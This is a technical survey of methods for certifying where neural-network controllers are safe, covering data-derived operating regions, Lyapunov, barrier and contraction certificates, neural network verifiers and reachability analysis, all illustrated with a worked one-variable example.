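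Take two anchors in the running example, at $x = 0.4$ and $x = 0.6$. Here $N = 2$ and $\tilde d = 0.2$, which gives $v = 0.0102$ for both. The point 0.5 lies 0.1 from each anchor, so each contributes $e^{-0.01/0.0204} = 0.613$, and

$$\alpha(0.5) = 1 - (1 - 0.613)^2 = 0.85$$

The point 0.7 is also 0.1 from its nearest anchor, but the other anchor is 0.3 away and contributes only 0.012, so the affinity at 0.7 is $1 - 0.387 \times 0.988 = 0.62$. At 0.85, where the learned policy fails, the affinity is about 0.047.

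If engineers know some bad points, they can push the affinity at those points below a limit, such as 0.01. The algorithm picks the bad point with the highest affinity, finds the anchor that contributes most to it, and multiplies that anchor's $v$ by a fixed factor below 1. It repeats this until every known bad point is under the limit, which Christensen and colleagues prove takes finitely many steps. With 0.85 as a known bad point and a factor of one half, a single step on the anchor at 0.6 cuts the affinity at 0.85 to 0.002, but it also cuts the affinity at the safe point 0.7 from 0.62 to 0.38. In their tests on artificial regions, this side effect removed at most 5% of the held-out good points that had been inside the region.

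A threshold on $\alpha$ then determines which points are inside the region. Christensen and colleagues set it by conformal calibration, which uses a held-out sample to bound an error rate. Their sample consists of good records that they held back from the construction. With 999 such records and a permitted exclusion rate of 10%, the threshold is the hundredth-lowest affinity. A future good record then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside, provided it comes from the same source as the held-back ones. The bound doesn't limit how many bad points fall inside.

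To compare the method with older ones, Christensen and colleagues drew 1,000 anchors from artificial regions with known boundaries. *Precision* is the share of accepted points that belong to the true region, and *recall* is the share of the true region's points that a method accepts. The table gives a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is the best possible.

| Method | Two separate discs | Banana shape | Five parameters |
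|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Mixture of Gaussian densities | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Christensen and colleagues' method | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |

The new method isn't the most accurate on any of these regions, and its inventors don't claim it is. They designed it for certification. It gives the same region whatever order the records arrive in, involves no random training, and has an explicit way to exclude known bad points. The support vector machine's poor score on the banana is probably due to its settings, since Schweidtmann and colleagues traced a similar shape well with one after tuning $\gamma$ differently.

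The threshold also matters a great deal in the five-parameter region. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel method accepted 86% of the points outside the true region, because small contributions from many anchors combine into a high affinity. Forty anchors that each contribute 0.1, for example, give an affinity of 0.985. In a separate set of tests that included this region, the method with calibrated thresholds rejected at least 93.6% of outside points.

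### The test on collision-avoidance data

Christensen and colleagues then tried the method on data for ACAS X, the next generation of the system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The full system needs more memory than current avionics have, so researchers have built versions that replace its stored decision rules with neural networks. One version advises on climbing and descending, the other on turning. The vertical data describe the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time to closest approach and the previous advice, and supplied 622,110 anchor points. The horizontal data have seven parameters and supplied 385,925 anchor points.

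For each version, the researchers compared the derived region with a known ODD at a million test points. They drew half the points from the ODD's ranges, widened by 10%, and generated the other half by shifting recorded states by small random amounts.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Precision if every test point is accepted | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision of the derived region | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
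| Recall at a threshold near zero | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The known ODD is only a box of parameter ranges, such as a relative altitude within 3,000 feet, so a precision above 0.99 means that nearly every accepted point lies within those ranges. The test didn't measure whether the networks give good advice at those points.

Recall is low because the recorded aircraft never visited large parts of the box, so many test points lie far from every anchor and the method correctly rejects them. More records of the same kind would hardly help. When Christensen and colleagues used 5,000 randomly chosen vertical anchors instead of all 622,110, recall near the zero threshold stayed at 0.63. The recall figures also understate how much of the box went unvisited, because half the test points lay close to recorded states, where the method accepts most readily.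 In the horizontal version, the choice of coordinates also makes the method treat bearings of 179° and −179° as opposite ends of a scale, although they are two degrees apart.

In another experiment, the researchers defined a forbidden area in the vertical data, where the intruder was within 300 feet vertically and no more than eight seconds from the closest approach. They removed the 62,192 records in this area from the total of 622,110, chose 20,000 anchors from the rest, and measured how often each method accepted held-out points from the forbidden area.

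| Method | Share of forbidden points accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernel method without bad points | 0.042 |
| Kernel method with the 62,192 records as bad points | 0.0055 |

The hull accepted more than half because it fills the space between intruders overhead and those below. Supplying the bad points led to 4,389 shrinking steps, which changed only 235 of the 20,000 kernels.

Even the 0.042 figure relies on human knowledge, because someone drew the forbidden area by hand and removed its records from the anchors. If those records had stayed in, a tenth of the anchors would have been near-collisions, and the method would have treated such states as normal operation.

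Building each of the two full regions took 11 to 14 hours on a powerful desktop computer. A twelve-parameter grid would need years of simulation, because its computing time depends on the number of cells rather than the number of records. But according to Christensen and colleagues, the typical gap between neighbouring records shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$ for $N$ records and $n$ parameters, so halving the gap takes $2^n$ times as many records, or 4,096 times as many with twelve parameters. Fewer are often enough in practice, because physical links between parameters confine real records to a small part of the space, which also leaves much of the box empty.

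### Familiar conditions and safe conditions

All these methods identify where the data are. Using the result as a safe operating region assumes that states seen before are safe, and the running example shows that this assumption can fail. Any region that includes all of the expert's recording contains its starting point, 0.9, but the learned policy diverges from there. A hundred more recordings from the same start would only strengthen the case for including 0.9. The state −0.7 is safe for the learned policy but absent from the recording, so the region leaves it out.

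Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived region includes any unsafe conditions that occur in the data and excludes valid conditions that don't. They also haven't tested how well the method works when records are wrongly labelled or when conditions change between development and use. They propose treating the region as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument, alongside exclusions that experts specify.

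Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, find that research on monitors for neural networks often blurs the same distinction. They separate the written ODD, the distribution of the training data and the *model scope*, which is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Their example is a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They found that only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) lay inside the written ODD. A boundary around the full training set would therefore have included 4,344 images from outside the conditions the designers had specified. Dario and colleagues removed those images before training, but this corrects only the mismatch between the training data and the written ODD, because the model can still fail on images similar to its training data and succeed on images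 unlike it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a detector of unfamiliar inputs by how many of the model's errors it catches, because a detector can be very good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity, such as the model's uncertainty, which can be high on a familiar input and low on an unfamiliar one.

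Knowing whether conditions resemble the training data is still useful. Schweidtmann and colleagues point out that without strong assumptions about the function, a fitted model can only be valid where training data are dense. There is therefore good reason for caution when conditions are unfamiliar, even though familiarity is only a weak reason for confidence.

### Labelling records by performance

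The inference is stronger if the recordings come from the learned policy itself. In a closed loop without randomness, if a run settles at the target, the loop also settles from every state along that run. In the running example, a successful run from 0.79 therefore shows that the loop also settles from 0.78, 0.76, 0.72 and all the states after them. This doesn't extend to nearby states the run never visited, since the loop diverges from 0.81.

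This suggests labelling records by how the controller performed and drawing the region around the successes. The kernel method could use such labels directly, with failures as its bad points. In *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024) search for the conditions in which a lane-change assistant meets its requirements, using "fuzzy behaviour oracles" that predict from the operating conditions whether the system will behave acceptably. They report a 55% improvement in scalability, which allowed them to use the assistant in a broader ODD.

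*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) shows the procedure in more detail for a camera-based object detector. A driving system acts on the detector's output, though the detector isn't itself a controller. The researchers ran it on several thousand road images annotated with weather, type of road and time of day, and added measures of brightness, contrast and blur. They labelled each image by whether the detector had made an error, and an algorithm grouped the conditions into ten clusters. The detector was reliable in eight of them. The researchers excluded the other two from the operational design domain (ODD), one of them typified by a very dark, low-contrast image of a city street at night. The ODD covered 87% of the validation images.

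Even inside this "reliable" ODD, the detector missed at least one object in roughly 40% of validation images. Few of these errors were dangerous; it missed a stopped car ahead in about 0.5% of images. But when the researchers used the same clusters as a monitor to flag doubtful images, the monitor flagged none of the dangerous misses. Weather and brightness are evidently not enough to predict whether the detector will err on a particular image. Labelling by performance is better than labelling by familiarity because it measures how well the detector works, but its precision is limited by the conditions that were recorded.

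Labels also become outdated. After the actuator in the running example wears, a data set that records only $x$ can contain the state 0.75 labeled as both a success and a failure.

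## Proving a region with Lyapunov and barrier functions

Recorded states do not establish how the system behaves between them, even if a region is drawn around them. Engineers can address this by proving a statement about every state in a region. They look for a *certificate*, a function of the state that reduces a question about infinitely long trajectories to an inequality about a single step. A program then checks the inequality across the whole region.

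### Energy that falls at every step

A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns each state a number that behaves like an energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step of the closed loop lowers the energy by at least a fixed share $\kappa$, the state must end up at the target, much as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. For plants that move in discrete steps, Li and colleagues give a condition equivalent to

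$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

For the running example, try $V = x^2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. Taking square roots turns the condition into $|g(x)| \le 0.949\,|x|$. Up to 0.53 the loop halves the state, so the condition holds with room to spare. For larger positive $x$ the next state is $2x - 0.8$, which gives

$$2x - 0.8 \le 0.949x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \le 0.761$$

The energy might fall at one state and rise at the next, so the proof covers a whole *level set*, which contains all states whose energy is below some value $\rho$. If the energy falls everywhere in the level set, a step from inside leads to a state with lower energy, which is also inside. The set is therefore forward invariant, and the energy keeps shrinking towards zero. Since every start in the level set settles at the target, the set is an inner approximation of the region of attraction. In the example, $\rho = 0.579$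 gives $|x| < 0.761$, or 95% of the true region.

A larger $\kappa$ shrinks the certified region but leaves more margin against disturbances. The certified boundary is 0.796 with $\kappa = 0.01$ and 0.619 with $\kappa = 0.5$. From 0.76 the policy moves to 0.72, so a gust that shifts the state by up to 0.04 can't push it out of the region. From 0.796 it moves only to 0.792, which leaves a margin of 0.004. Li and colleagues argue more generally that if disturbances add at most $\kappa\rho$ to the energy at each step, the loop stays in the level set, because $(1-\kappa)\rho + \kappa\rho = \rho$.

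The same inequality can account for actuator wear. If the actuator may deliver anywhere from 90% to 100% of each push, the condition has to hold for every strength in that range, and the weakest actuator lowers the boundary to 0.685. That certificate covers both a new plant and a worn one, but the program has one more variable to check.

The inequality also bounds the settling time, though often loosely. It guarantees that a loop starting at 0.76 will be within 0.01 of the target after 83 steps, but the actual loop gets that close in nine.

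### Safety without convergence

An aircraft in a holding pattern never converges to a point, so no Lyapunov function of this kind can prove it safe. A *barrier function* $h$ can. It is zero or positive on the set that engineers want to certify and negative outside. Li and colleagues state the condition for plants that move continuously, with $f$ now standing for the rate of change of the state:

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \ge -\alpha\,h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

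The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. It may be negative, but only by an amount that shrinks to nothing as $h$ approaches zero, so $h$ never crosses zero. The counterpart for discrete steps is

$$h(g(x)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

In the running example, let $h = 0.8 - |x|$. One step doubles $h$ where the policy's cut-off applies. Elsewhere, it halves the state, so $h$ grows. The condition therefore holds for all $|x| \le 0.8$, including the point 0.8, which no Lyapunov certificate could include. The set also has to lie inside the constraint set, and it does because the limit is 2.

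A *control barrier function* relaxes the condition by requiring only that at least one permitted action satisfy it. In the example, $h = 1 - |x|$ qualifies because a full push moves the state from 0.9 to 0.8. It certifies part of the recoverable set, which may include states that the learned policy cannot handle.

### From a level set to a box

Algebra is enough to prove a region for a plant with one state variable. For a plant with six state variables and a neural network policy, engineers use a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which a team based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops. The verifier combines the plant's equations, the policy and the Lyapunov function into one calculation made of simple operations, then tries to prove that the result stays positive for every input in a box, meaning a range for each variable.

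Level sets are usually not boxes. Earlier methods therefore required the energy to fall throughout a box $\mathcal{B}$ and then took the largest level set that fitted inside. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, changed the requirement. For every $x$ in $\mathcal{B}$, they ask that

$$\big[\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\,\big] \quad \text{or} \quad V(x) \ge \rho$$

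States with energy of $\rho$ or more automatically satisfy the new requirement. On the box from −1 to 1, the running example fails the old requirement because the energy rises at 0.9, but it meets the new one with $\rho = 0.579$.

The certified region is now the part of the box with energy below $\rho$, and it may reach the walls. Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a plant whose two state variables both shrink by 10% at every step. With $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and a box of ±1, the old method certifies the disc of radius 1, which is 79% of the square, while the new method certifies the whole square. The gain grows quickly with the number of variables. The ball certified by the old method would fill only 8% of the box if the same plant had six variables, and 0.25% if it had ten.

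### Bounds that cover every point

The simplest way to cover infinitely many states at once is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. On the box from −0.76 to 0.76, $2x$ lies between −1.52 and 1.52, and the policy's action lies between −0.8 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds their sum between −2.32 and 2.32, which extends far outside the box, so the check fails. The true range is −0.72 to 0.72. The estimate is too wide because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$. It allows for $2x = 1.52$ together with a push of +0.8, although the policy never pushes outwards.

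Splitting the box into smaller pieces helps. On $[0.6, 0.76]$ the policy always outputs −0.8 and $2x$ runs from 1.2 to 1.52, so the piece maps into $[0.4, 0.72]$, which is exact and lies within the box. This still doesn't prove that the energy falls, because the highest new energy, $0.72^2 = 0.518$, exceeds the lowest permitted value on the piece, $0.9 \times 0.6^2 = 0.324$. To prove that, the pieces would have to be about 0.001 wide next to 0.76 and arbitrarily narrow near the target.

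Linear bounds avoid this by keeping $x$ in the formula. Between 0 and 0.76, the graph of the policy lies above the line $-1.5x$ and below the straight line that joins its two end points, which is $-1.053x$. Adding $2x$ gives

$$0.5x \le g(x) \le 0.947x$$

Since 0.947 is below 0.949, this one calculation proves the energy condition on the whole piece. The negative side is a mirror image, so two pieces are enough.

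A network needs one such pair of lines for each neuron. In the common ReLU network, a neuron computes a weighted sum $y$ of its inputs and outputs the larger of $y$ and 0. If $y$ can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \max(y, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is a slope that the program can choose. A neuron whose range doesn't include zero needs no approximation, because it is linear over that range.

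The program passes these bounds backwards through the calculation. Let $F(x)$ be the quantity that has to be positive, such as $(1-\kappa)V(x) - V(g(x))$. Suppose the last operation adds up the last layer's neurons with certain weights. To get a lower bound on $F$, the program replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed those neurons and repeats the replacement one layer further back. At the end only the state variables remain:

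$$F(x) \ge a^\top x + b \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{B}$$

A linear lower bound on $F$ takes its lowest value on a box when variables with positive coefficients are at the lower end of their range and the others are at the upper end. If that value is positive, $F$ is positive throughout the box. The program has similar linear bounds for products, sines and other operations, so the same procedure handles the plant's equations. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for a pass to that needed for one gradient calculation in ordinary training.

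When the bound is too low, the program uses *branch-and-bound*, splitting the box in two and bounding each half separately. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds because fewer neurons can switch between zero and positive, and the lines lie closer to the curves they replace. α,β-CROWN usually splits along the variable whose coefficient in $a$ times the width of the box is largest, since that variable contributes most to the spread of the bound. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

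The target needs special treatment because both energies are zero there, so $F$ is also zero and no lower bound on it can be strictly positive. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the target, like the cut at 0 that made the proof work in the example. Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of one millionth in a sample program. For continuous plants, they leave out a small area around the target, so the proof shows only that trajectories reach that area and remain there.

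### Counterexamples and the "unknown" verdict

Before attempting a proof, α,β-CROWN searches for a state that violates the inequality. It starts from many states at once, moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse, and moves any that leave the box back to its nearest edge. This method, called projected gradient descent, takes little compute and often finds violations quickly, but finding none doesn't prove that the inequality holds. The program then computes the bounds once for the whole box and starts splitting the box if they are inconclusive. As the pieces get smaller, it also searches them for violations.

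The run ends with a verdict of verified, falsified or unknown. "Unknown" means the program ran out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, so the inequality may still be true.

To find the largest region they can certify, Yang and colleagues start from an estimate of $\rho$, raise or lower it until they have one value that passes and one that doesn't, and then bisect between the two. They count an unknown verdict as a failure, so the size of a certified region can depend on how long the verifier runs as well as on the policy.

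A policy may still work from a state that is a genuine counterexample. Suppose engineers try to certify $|x| < 0.78$ in the running example, still with $V = x^2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. The search can return 0.77, where one step leads to 0.74 and lowers the energy by 7.6% instead of the required 10%, even though the policy brings the plant from 0.77 to the target. The counterexample rules out this combination of $V$, $\kappa$ and $\rho$, and a smaller $\kappa$ would include the state.

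### Training the policy and its certificate together

A trained policy doesn't come with a Lyapunov function, and a simple guess such as $x^2$ may fit a complicated plant badly. Yang and colleagues therefore train the policy and $V$ at the same time, so that each can adapt to the other. They build some of the requirements into the formulas. One form of $V$ is quadratic:

$$V(x) = (x - x^*)^\top (\epsilon I + R^\top R)(x - x^*)$$

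Training adjusts the matrix $R$, but $V$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any $R$, so the verifier doesn't have to check either property. A second form of $V$ adds a small neural network and has the same guarantee. The policy is also constructed so that it always outputs the correct resting action at the target.

Training then alternates between searching for states that violate the energy condition and updating the policy and $V$ to reduce the violations at all the states found so far. Some earlier methods searched with exact solvers in every round, which was slow. Yang and colleagues search with projected gradient descent and run the verifier once, after training. They penalise violations only inside the level set, since the condition need not hold outside it.

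Without a further incentive, training could succeed by shrinking the region to almost nothing. The researchers therefore pick states the region should include and penalise the policy and $V$ for leaving them out. They begin with a small box and enlarge it gradually. They also penalise large weights so that the networks change less sharply, which makes the later proof easier.

A policy can be hard to verify even when searches find no counterexamples. *Certified training* addresses this by including the verifier's lower bound in the training objective. The bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can raise it directly. The method keeps a list of boxes that cover the region and splits any box whose bound stays below zero. Li and colleagues report that a policy trained this way for a simplified drone was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples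 alone.

These methods train a new, certified policy, so they are less useful to someone who already has a policy trained for performance and wants to know where it works.

### What researchers have certified

Yang and colleagues' method made such proofs practical for plants with more than a few state variables. Earlier work with neural certificates had mostly handled two, and four at most. The pendulums in that work also had motors with eight times the torque needed to hold the arm horizontal. Yang and colleagues certified a pendulum whose motor had a third of the torque needed to hold the arm horizontal, so it could hold the arm still only within about 19 degrees of upright.

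They also certified policies that don't measure the full state. One balances a pendulum while measuring only its angle. Another keeps a drone at a constant height using six distance readings from a laser sensor. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, as in most work of this kind. In both systems, a second network called an observer estimates the state from the measurements. The errors in its estimate become additional state variables, so the number of state variables doubles.

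To compare speed, Yang and colleagues ran their verifier on policies that Wu and colleagues had trained with an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming, an exact but slow technique. Verification took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart balancing a pole, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a simplified vertical take-off aircraft. Yang and colleagues also found an error in the earlier code, which took a minimum where it needed a maximum. The code therefore skipped every state in which any of the aircraft's six variables was within 0.1 of zero, which is 47% of the box. They left the error in for the timing test so that both programs checked the same states. With the error corrected, the earlier method could no longer train a policy for that aircraft.

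A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests such programs by giving them all the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 80 problems on the Lyapunov condition for a drone with six state variables. Each problem covers a ring of states between two energy levels. α,β-CROWN and the newer Vibecheck both solved all 80, proving the condition in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. No other program proved the condition in any of them. Proofs typically took α,β-CROWN 13 to 15 seconds and Vibecheck 9 to 11.

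The agreement between the two programs is reassuring because separate teams wrote them. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, using an AI coding assistant. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT, the program in fourth place. They also caution that verdicts on cases very close to the boundary can depend on how computers round numbers.

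These benchmark problems model the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations. The proofs therefore apply to that model rather than to a real drone.

A second set of problems in the competition tests certificates for safety without convergence, on plants with two to six state variables. For each problem, a program has to prove that the certified set meets the safety constraint and that the loop never leaves that set, or find a counterexample. Three programs solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The problems include certificates from before and after fine-tuning, which may explain the even split.

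### Contraction, and a drone with ten state variables

A *contraction* certificate proves that the distance between any two trajectories always shrinks. A vehicle that starts slightly off a planned path will therefore converge to it, which is useful for a drone that has to follow a route. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) certified a drone with ten state variables this way in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*.

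The distance doesn't have to be the ordinary one. A matrix $M(x)$ sets how much each direction counts at each state, and the plant contracts at rate $c$ if

$$M J + J^\top M + \dot{M} + 2cM \preceq 0$$

throughout the region. Here $J$ describes how small changes in the state alter its rate of change, $\dot M$ is the change in $M$ along the motion, and $\preceq 0$ means that the expression is not positive in any direction. The distance $d$ between two trajectories $x$ and $x'$ then shrinks exponentially:

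$$d(x(t), x'(t)) \le e^{-ct}\, d(x(0), x'(0))$$

The running example shows why $M$ should vary. With ordinary distance, the loop contracts only up to 0.53, because it halves the gap between two states below that point and doubles the gap above it. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 move to 0.4 and 0.6, although both settle at the target. A distance that gives more weight to gaps near 0.8 can certify more of the region, because each step moves the pair to states where gaps have less weight.

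Harapanahalli and colleagues train the policy and $M$ together and include the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The bounds give a range for each of the 100 entries of a ten-by-ten matrix. Testing every combination of extreme values would require $2^{100}$ checks. A known theorem reduces this to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Training and certification took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation.

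The method works partly because the researchers rewrote the formula before bounding it. In a one-variable example, they assign a range to each quantity in the condition and bound the result using two algebraically equivalent forms. The usual form gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove contraction, while the rewritten form gives −5 to 0, which does prove it. As with $2x$ and the policy's action earlier, the bounds are loose when the same quantity appears several times.

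Unlike a level set, a contraction region need not be forward invariant. Its guarantee applies only while both trajectories, and the shortest path between them, stay inside the region, which has to be proved separately.

The table lists these results. Yang and colleagues show their certified regions as two-dimensional slices and do not report volumes, so their rows give the box that contains the region, measured as distances on either side of the target.

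| System | State variables | Networks | Verification time | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Yang and colleagues) | 2 | Policy with 4 layers of 8 neurons, $V$ with layers of 16, 16 and 8 | 33 s | Box: 12 in both variables |
| Vehicle following a path (Yang and colleagues) | 2 | As above | 39 s | Box: 3 in both variables |
| Pendulum, angle only (Yang and colleagues) | 4 | Policy with 3 layers of 8, observer with 2 layers of 8 | 94 s | Box: 72° in angle, 18° in its estimate |
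| Drone in a plane (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | Policy with 2 layers of 8 | 1.1 hours | Box: 0.75 m in position, 90° in tilt |
| Drone in a plane, laser sensor (Yang and colleagues) | 8 | Policy and observer with 2 layers of 8 each | 8.9 hours | Box: 0.1 m in height, 36° in tilt |
| Drone in a plane, network as model (Ladner and colleagues) | 6 | 275 parameters | Typically 9–15 s per proof | Ring between two energy levels |
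| Drone (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Policy and metric networks | Under 10 minutes, including training | One box, for contraction |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the rows differ in the property they prove and in how much of the state space each proof covers.

### What limits scale

The main obstacle is the number of state variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of pieces in a box, as it does the number of cells in a hand-made grid. If a proof needs pieces a sixteenth as wide as the box in every direction, it needs 256 pieces with two variables and almost 17 million with six. Splitting only where the bounds are loose reduces these numbers, but they still grow with every variable. The number of corner checks in the contraction method also doubles with each added variable.

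A larger network is not necessarily harder to verify. In VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the Lyapunov problems involve only 275 parameters. The image problems ask whether small changes to an image's pixels can change the classifier's answer. Over such a small region, most neurons stay either on or off, so the linear bounds remain tight. A Lyapunov proof has to cover a wide range of states, across which the policy is supposed to change its behaviour.

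Larger networks make the bounds looser because each layer adds approximation error, which is one reason the certified policies in the table are tiny. Yang and colleagues would like to handle camera and point cloud inputs but haven't done so yet. For image inputs, the proof would also need a mathematical description of how each state of the world produces an image.

### How much of the true region a proof gives up

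The loss is 5% for the running example, but a similar loss in every direction compounds with more variables, removing about a quarter of the volume with six and 40% with ten. Where researchers have tested policies outside their certified regions, the policies also worked there. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the pendulum with angle-only observations and a stronger motor reached the upright position from many starts outside the certified region, and the drone with the laser sensor reached its target height from most states in the box. These simulations don't measure the size of the gap.

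The certified region can be smaller than the true region for several reasons. The level sets of $V$ may not match the true region's shape, particularly if $V$ is quadratic and its level sets are ellipsoids. A positive $\kappa$ excludes states from which the loop settles slowly at first. Loose bounds and time limits exclude states where the inequality holds but the verifier can't prove it. Engineers can reduce these losses with a more flexible $V$, a smaller $\kappa$ or more computing time. On the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, for instance, the regions that Yang and colleagues certified strictly contain those from all the earlier methods they compared.

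Training a policy so that its region can be proved may also shrink that region, because it favours small networks with small weights, which may work in fewer states than a policy trained purely for performance. Comparing the certified region with the policy's true region doesn't measure this loss. A certificate that covers 95% of the smaller region could cover a much lower share of the states where a better policy works.

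## Computing where the closed loop can go

Reachability analysis works with whatever policy the engineers already have, whereas most certificate methods train the policy and its certificate together. The engineers choose a set of starting states, compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can be in one step later, and repeat from the new set. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, every starting state is safe for the number of steps they computed.

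### One set after another

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, because a neural network bends and folds even a simple box. Tools therefore enclose each set in a simpler shape:

$$\hat{\mathcal{X}}_{t+1} \supseteq g(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_t)$$

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for a plant that moves continuously while the network updates its action at fixed intervals. For each interval, the tool first bounds the actions the network can output anywhere in the current set of states. It then bounds the plant's motion under all those actions, including the motion between updates. The set at the end of the interval is the starting set for the next one.

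An enclosure contains every state that the loop reaches, and it may also contain states that the loop never reaches. These extra states can only shrink the proved region, so it is an inner approximation of the true region.

Errors accumulate because each step's enclosure is computed from the previous one. The table shows bounds on the running example for starting states between 0.6 and 0.7, computed with interval arithmetic.

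| Step | True set | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.1 | −2.4 to 3.2 |

At step 4 the loop is within 0.1 of the target, but the computed set extends past the limit of 2 in both directions, so the proof fails. Where the policy outputs $-1.5x$, interval arithmetic adds the width of $1.5x$ to the width of $2x$. The computed set therefore becomes 3.5 times as wide at each step, while the true set's width halves. Starting from a set a tenth as wide would postpone the failure by only about two steps.

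Linear bounds prevent this growth. Between 0.4 and 0.6 they give $0.5x \le g(x) \le x - 0.2$, so the next state lies between 0.2 and 0.4, which is exact. Over many steps, a tool can go further and express the current state as a function of the starting state. One way to do this is a Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial $p$ and an error interval:

$$x_t \in p(x_0) + [a, b]$$

The polynomial expresses how $x_t$ depends on $x_0$, so only the interval accumulates error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues find that such methods often give more accurate sets than methods that track only ranges, particularly for large starting sets, nonlinear plants and long horizons. However, polynomials in many variables require a lot of computation.

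The choice of shape causes a separate error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant rotates its two-variable state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice the square's area. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new box at every step computes a set with 256 times the area. Zonotopes, which are polytopes built from pairs of parallel faces, can rotate with the plant and avoid this error.

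The result holds only for the number of steps computed. A start at 0.8001 passes a ten-step analysis, just as it passes a ten-step test run. To cover unlimited time, engineers can show that the computed set ends up inside a forward invariant set. In the running example, two steps take all starts between 0.76 and 0.79 to states between 0.64 and 0.76. The Lyapunov certificate from the previous section covers those states, so combining the two methods extends the upper limit of the proven region from 0.761 to 0.79.

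### Splitting the starting states into a map

Engineers can divide a large starting set into cells and analyse each one separately, since a single verdict is of little use when the set contains both safe and unsafe starts. The analysis proves a cell safe if its computed sets never touch the unsafe states, and unsafe if one of those sets lies entirely within the unsafe states. Otherwise the cell remains undecided.

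In the running example, eight cells of width 0.25 cover the range from 0 to 2. The first three are safe and the last four are unsafe. The cell from 0.75 to 1 contains the boundary at 0.8, so no bound can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe. Cutting it in half makes it possible to prove the upper half, from 0.875 to 1, unsafe, but the lower half remains undecided. With more state variables, the boundary passes through many cells. A flat boundary across a grid with 100 cells per dimension crosses about 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in six.

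Smaller cells also have tighter bounds. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, bound a smooth network on a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ from its value, slope and curvature at the centre. The remaining error term is

$$\frac{L}{6}\,\varepsilon^3$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the curvature can change. Halving the radius reduces this term to an eighth. A simpler bound that uses only the value at the centre has an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, which merely halves. But halving a cell in every direction produces $2^n$ smaller cells, or 64 with six state variables.

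*Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* (Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, 2019) presents an algorithm that builds a map without a grid. It applies to piecewise affine closed loops, where the states divide into polytopes and the loop follows one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. A ReLU network combined with a piecewise affine plant always has this form. The running example has three pieces, one where the policy outputs $-1.5x$ and one on each side where its output is cut off.

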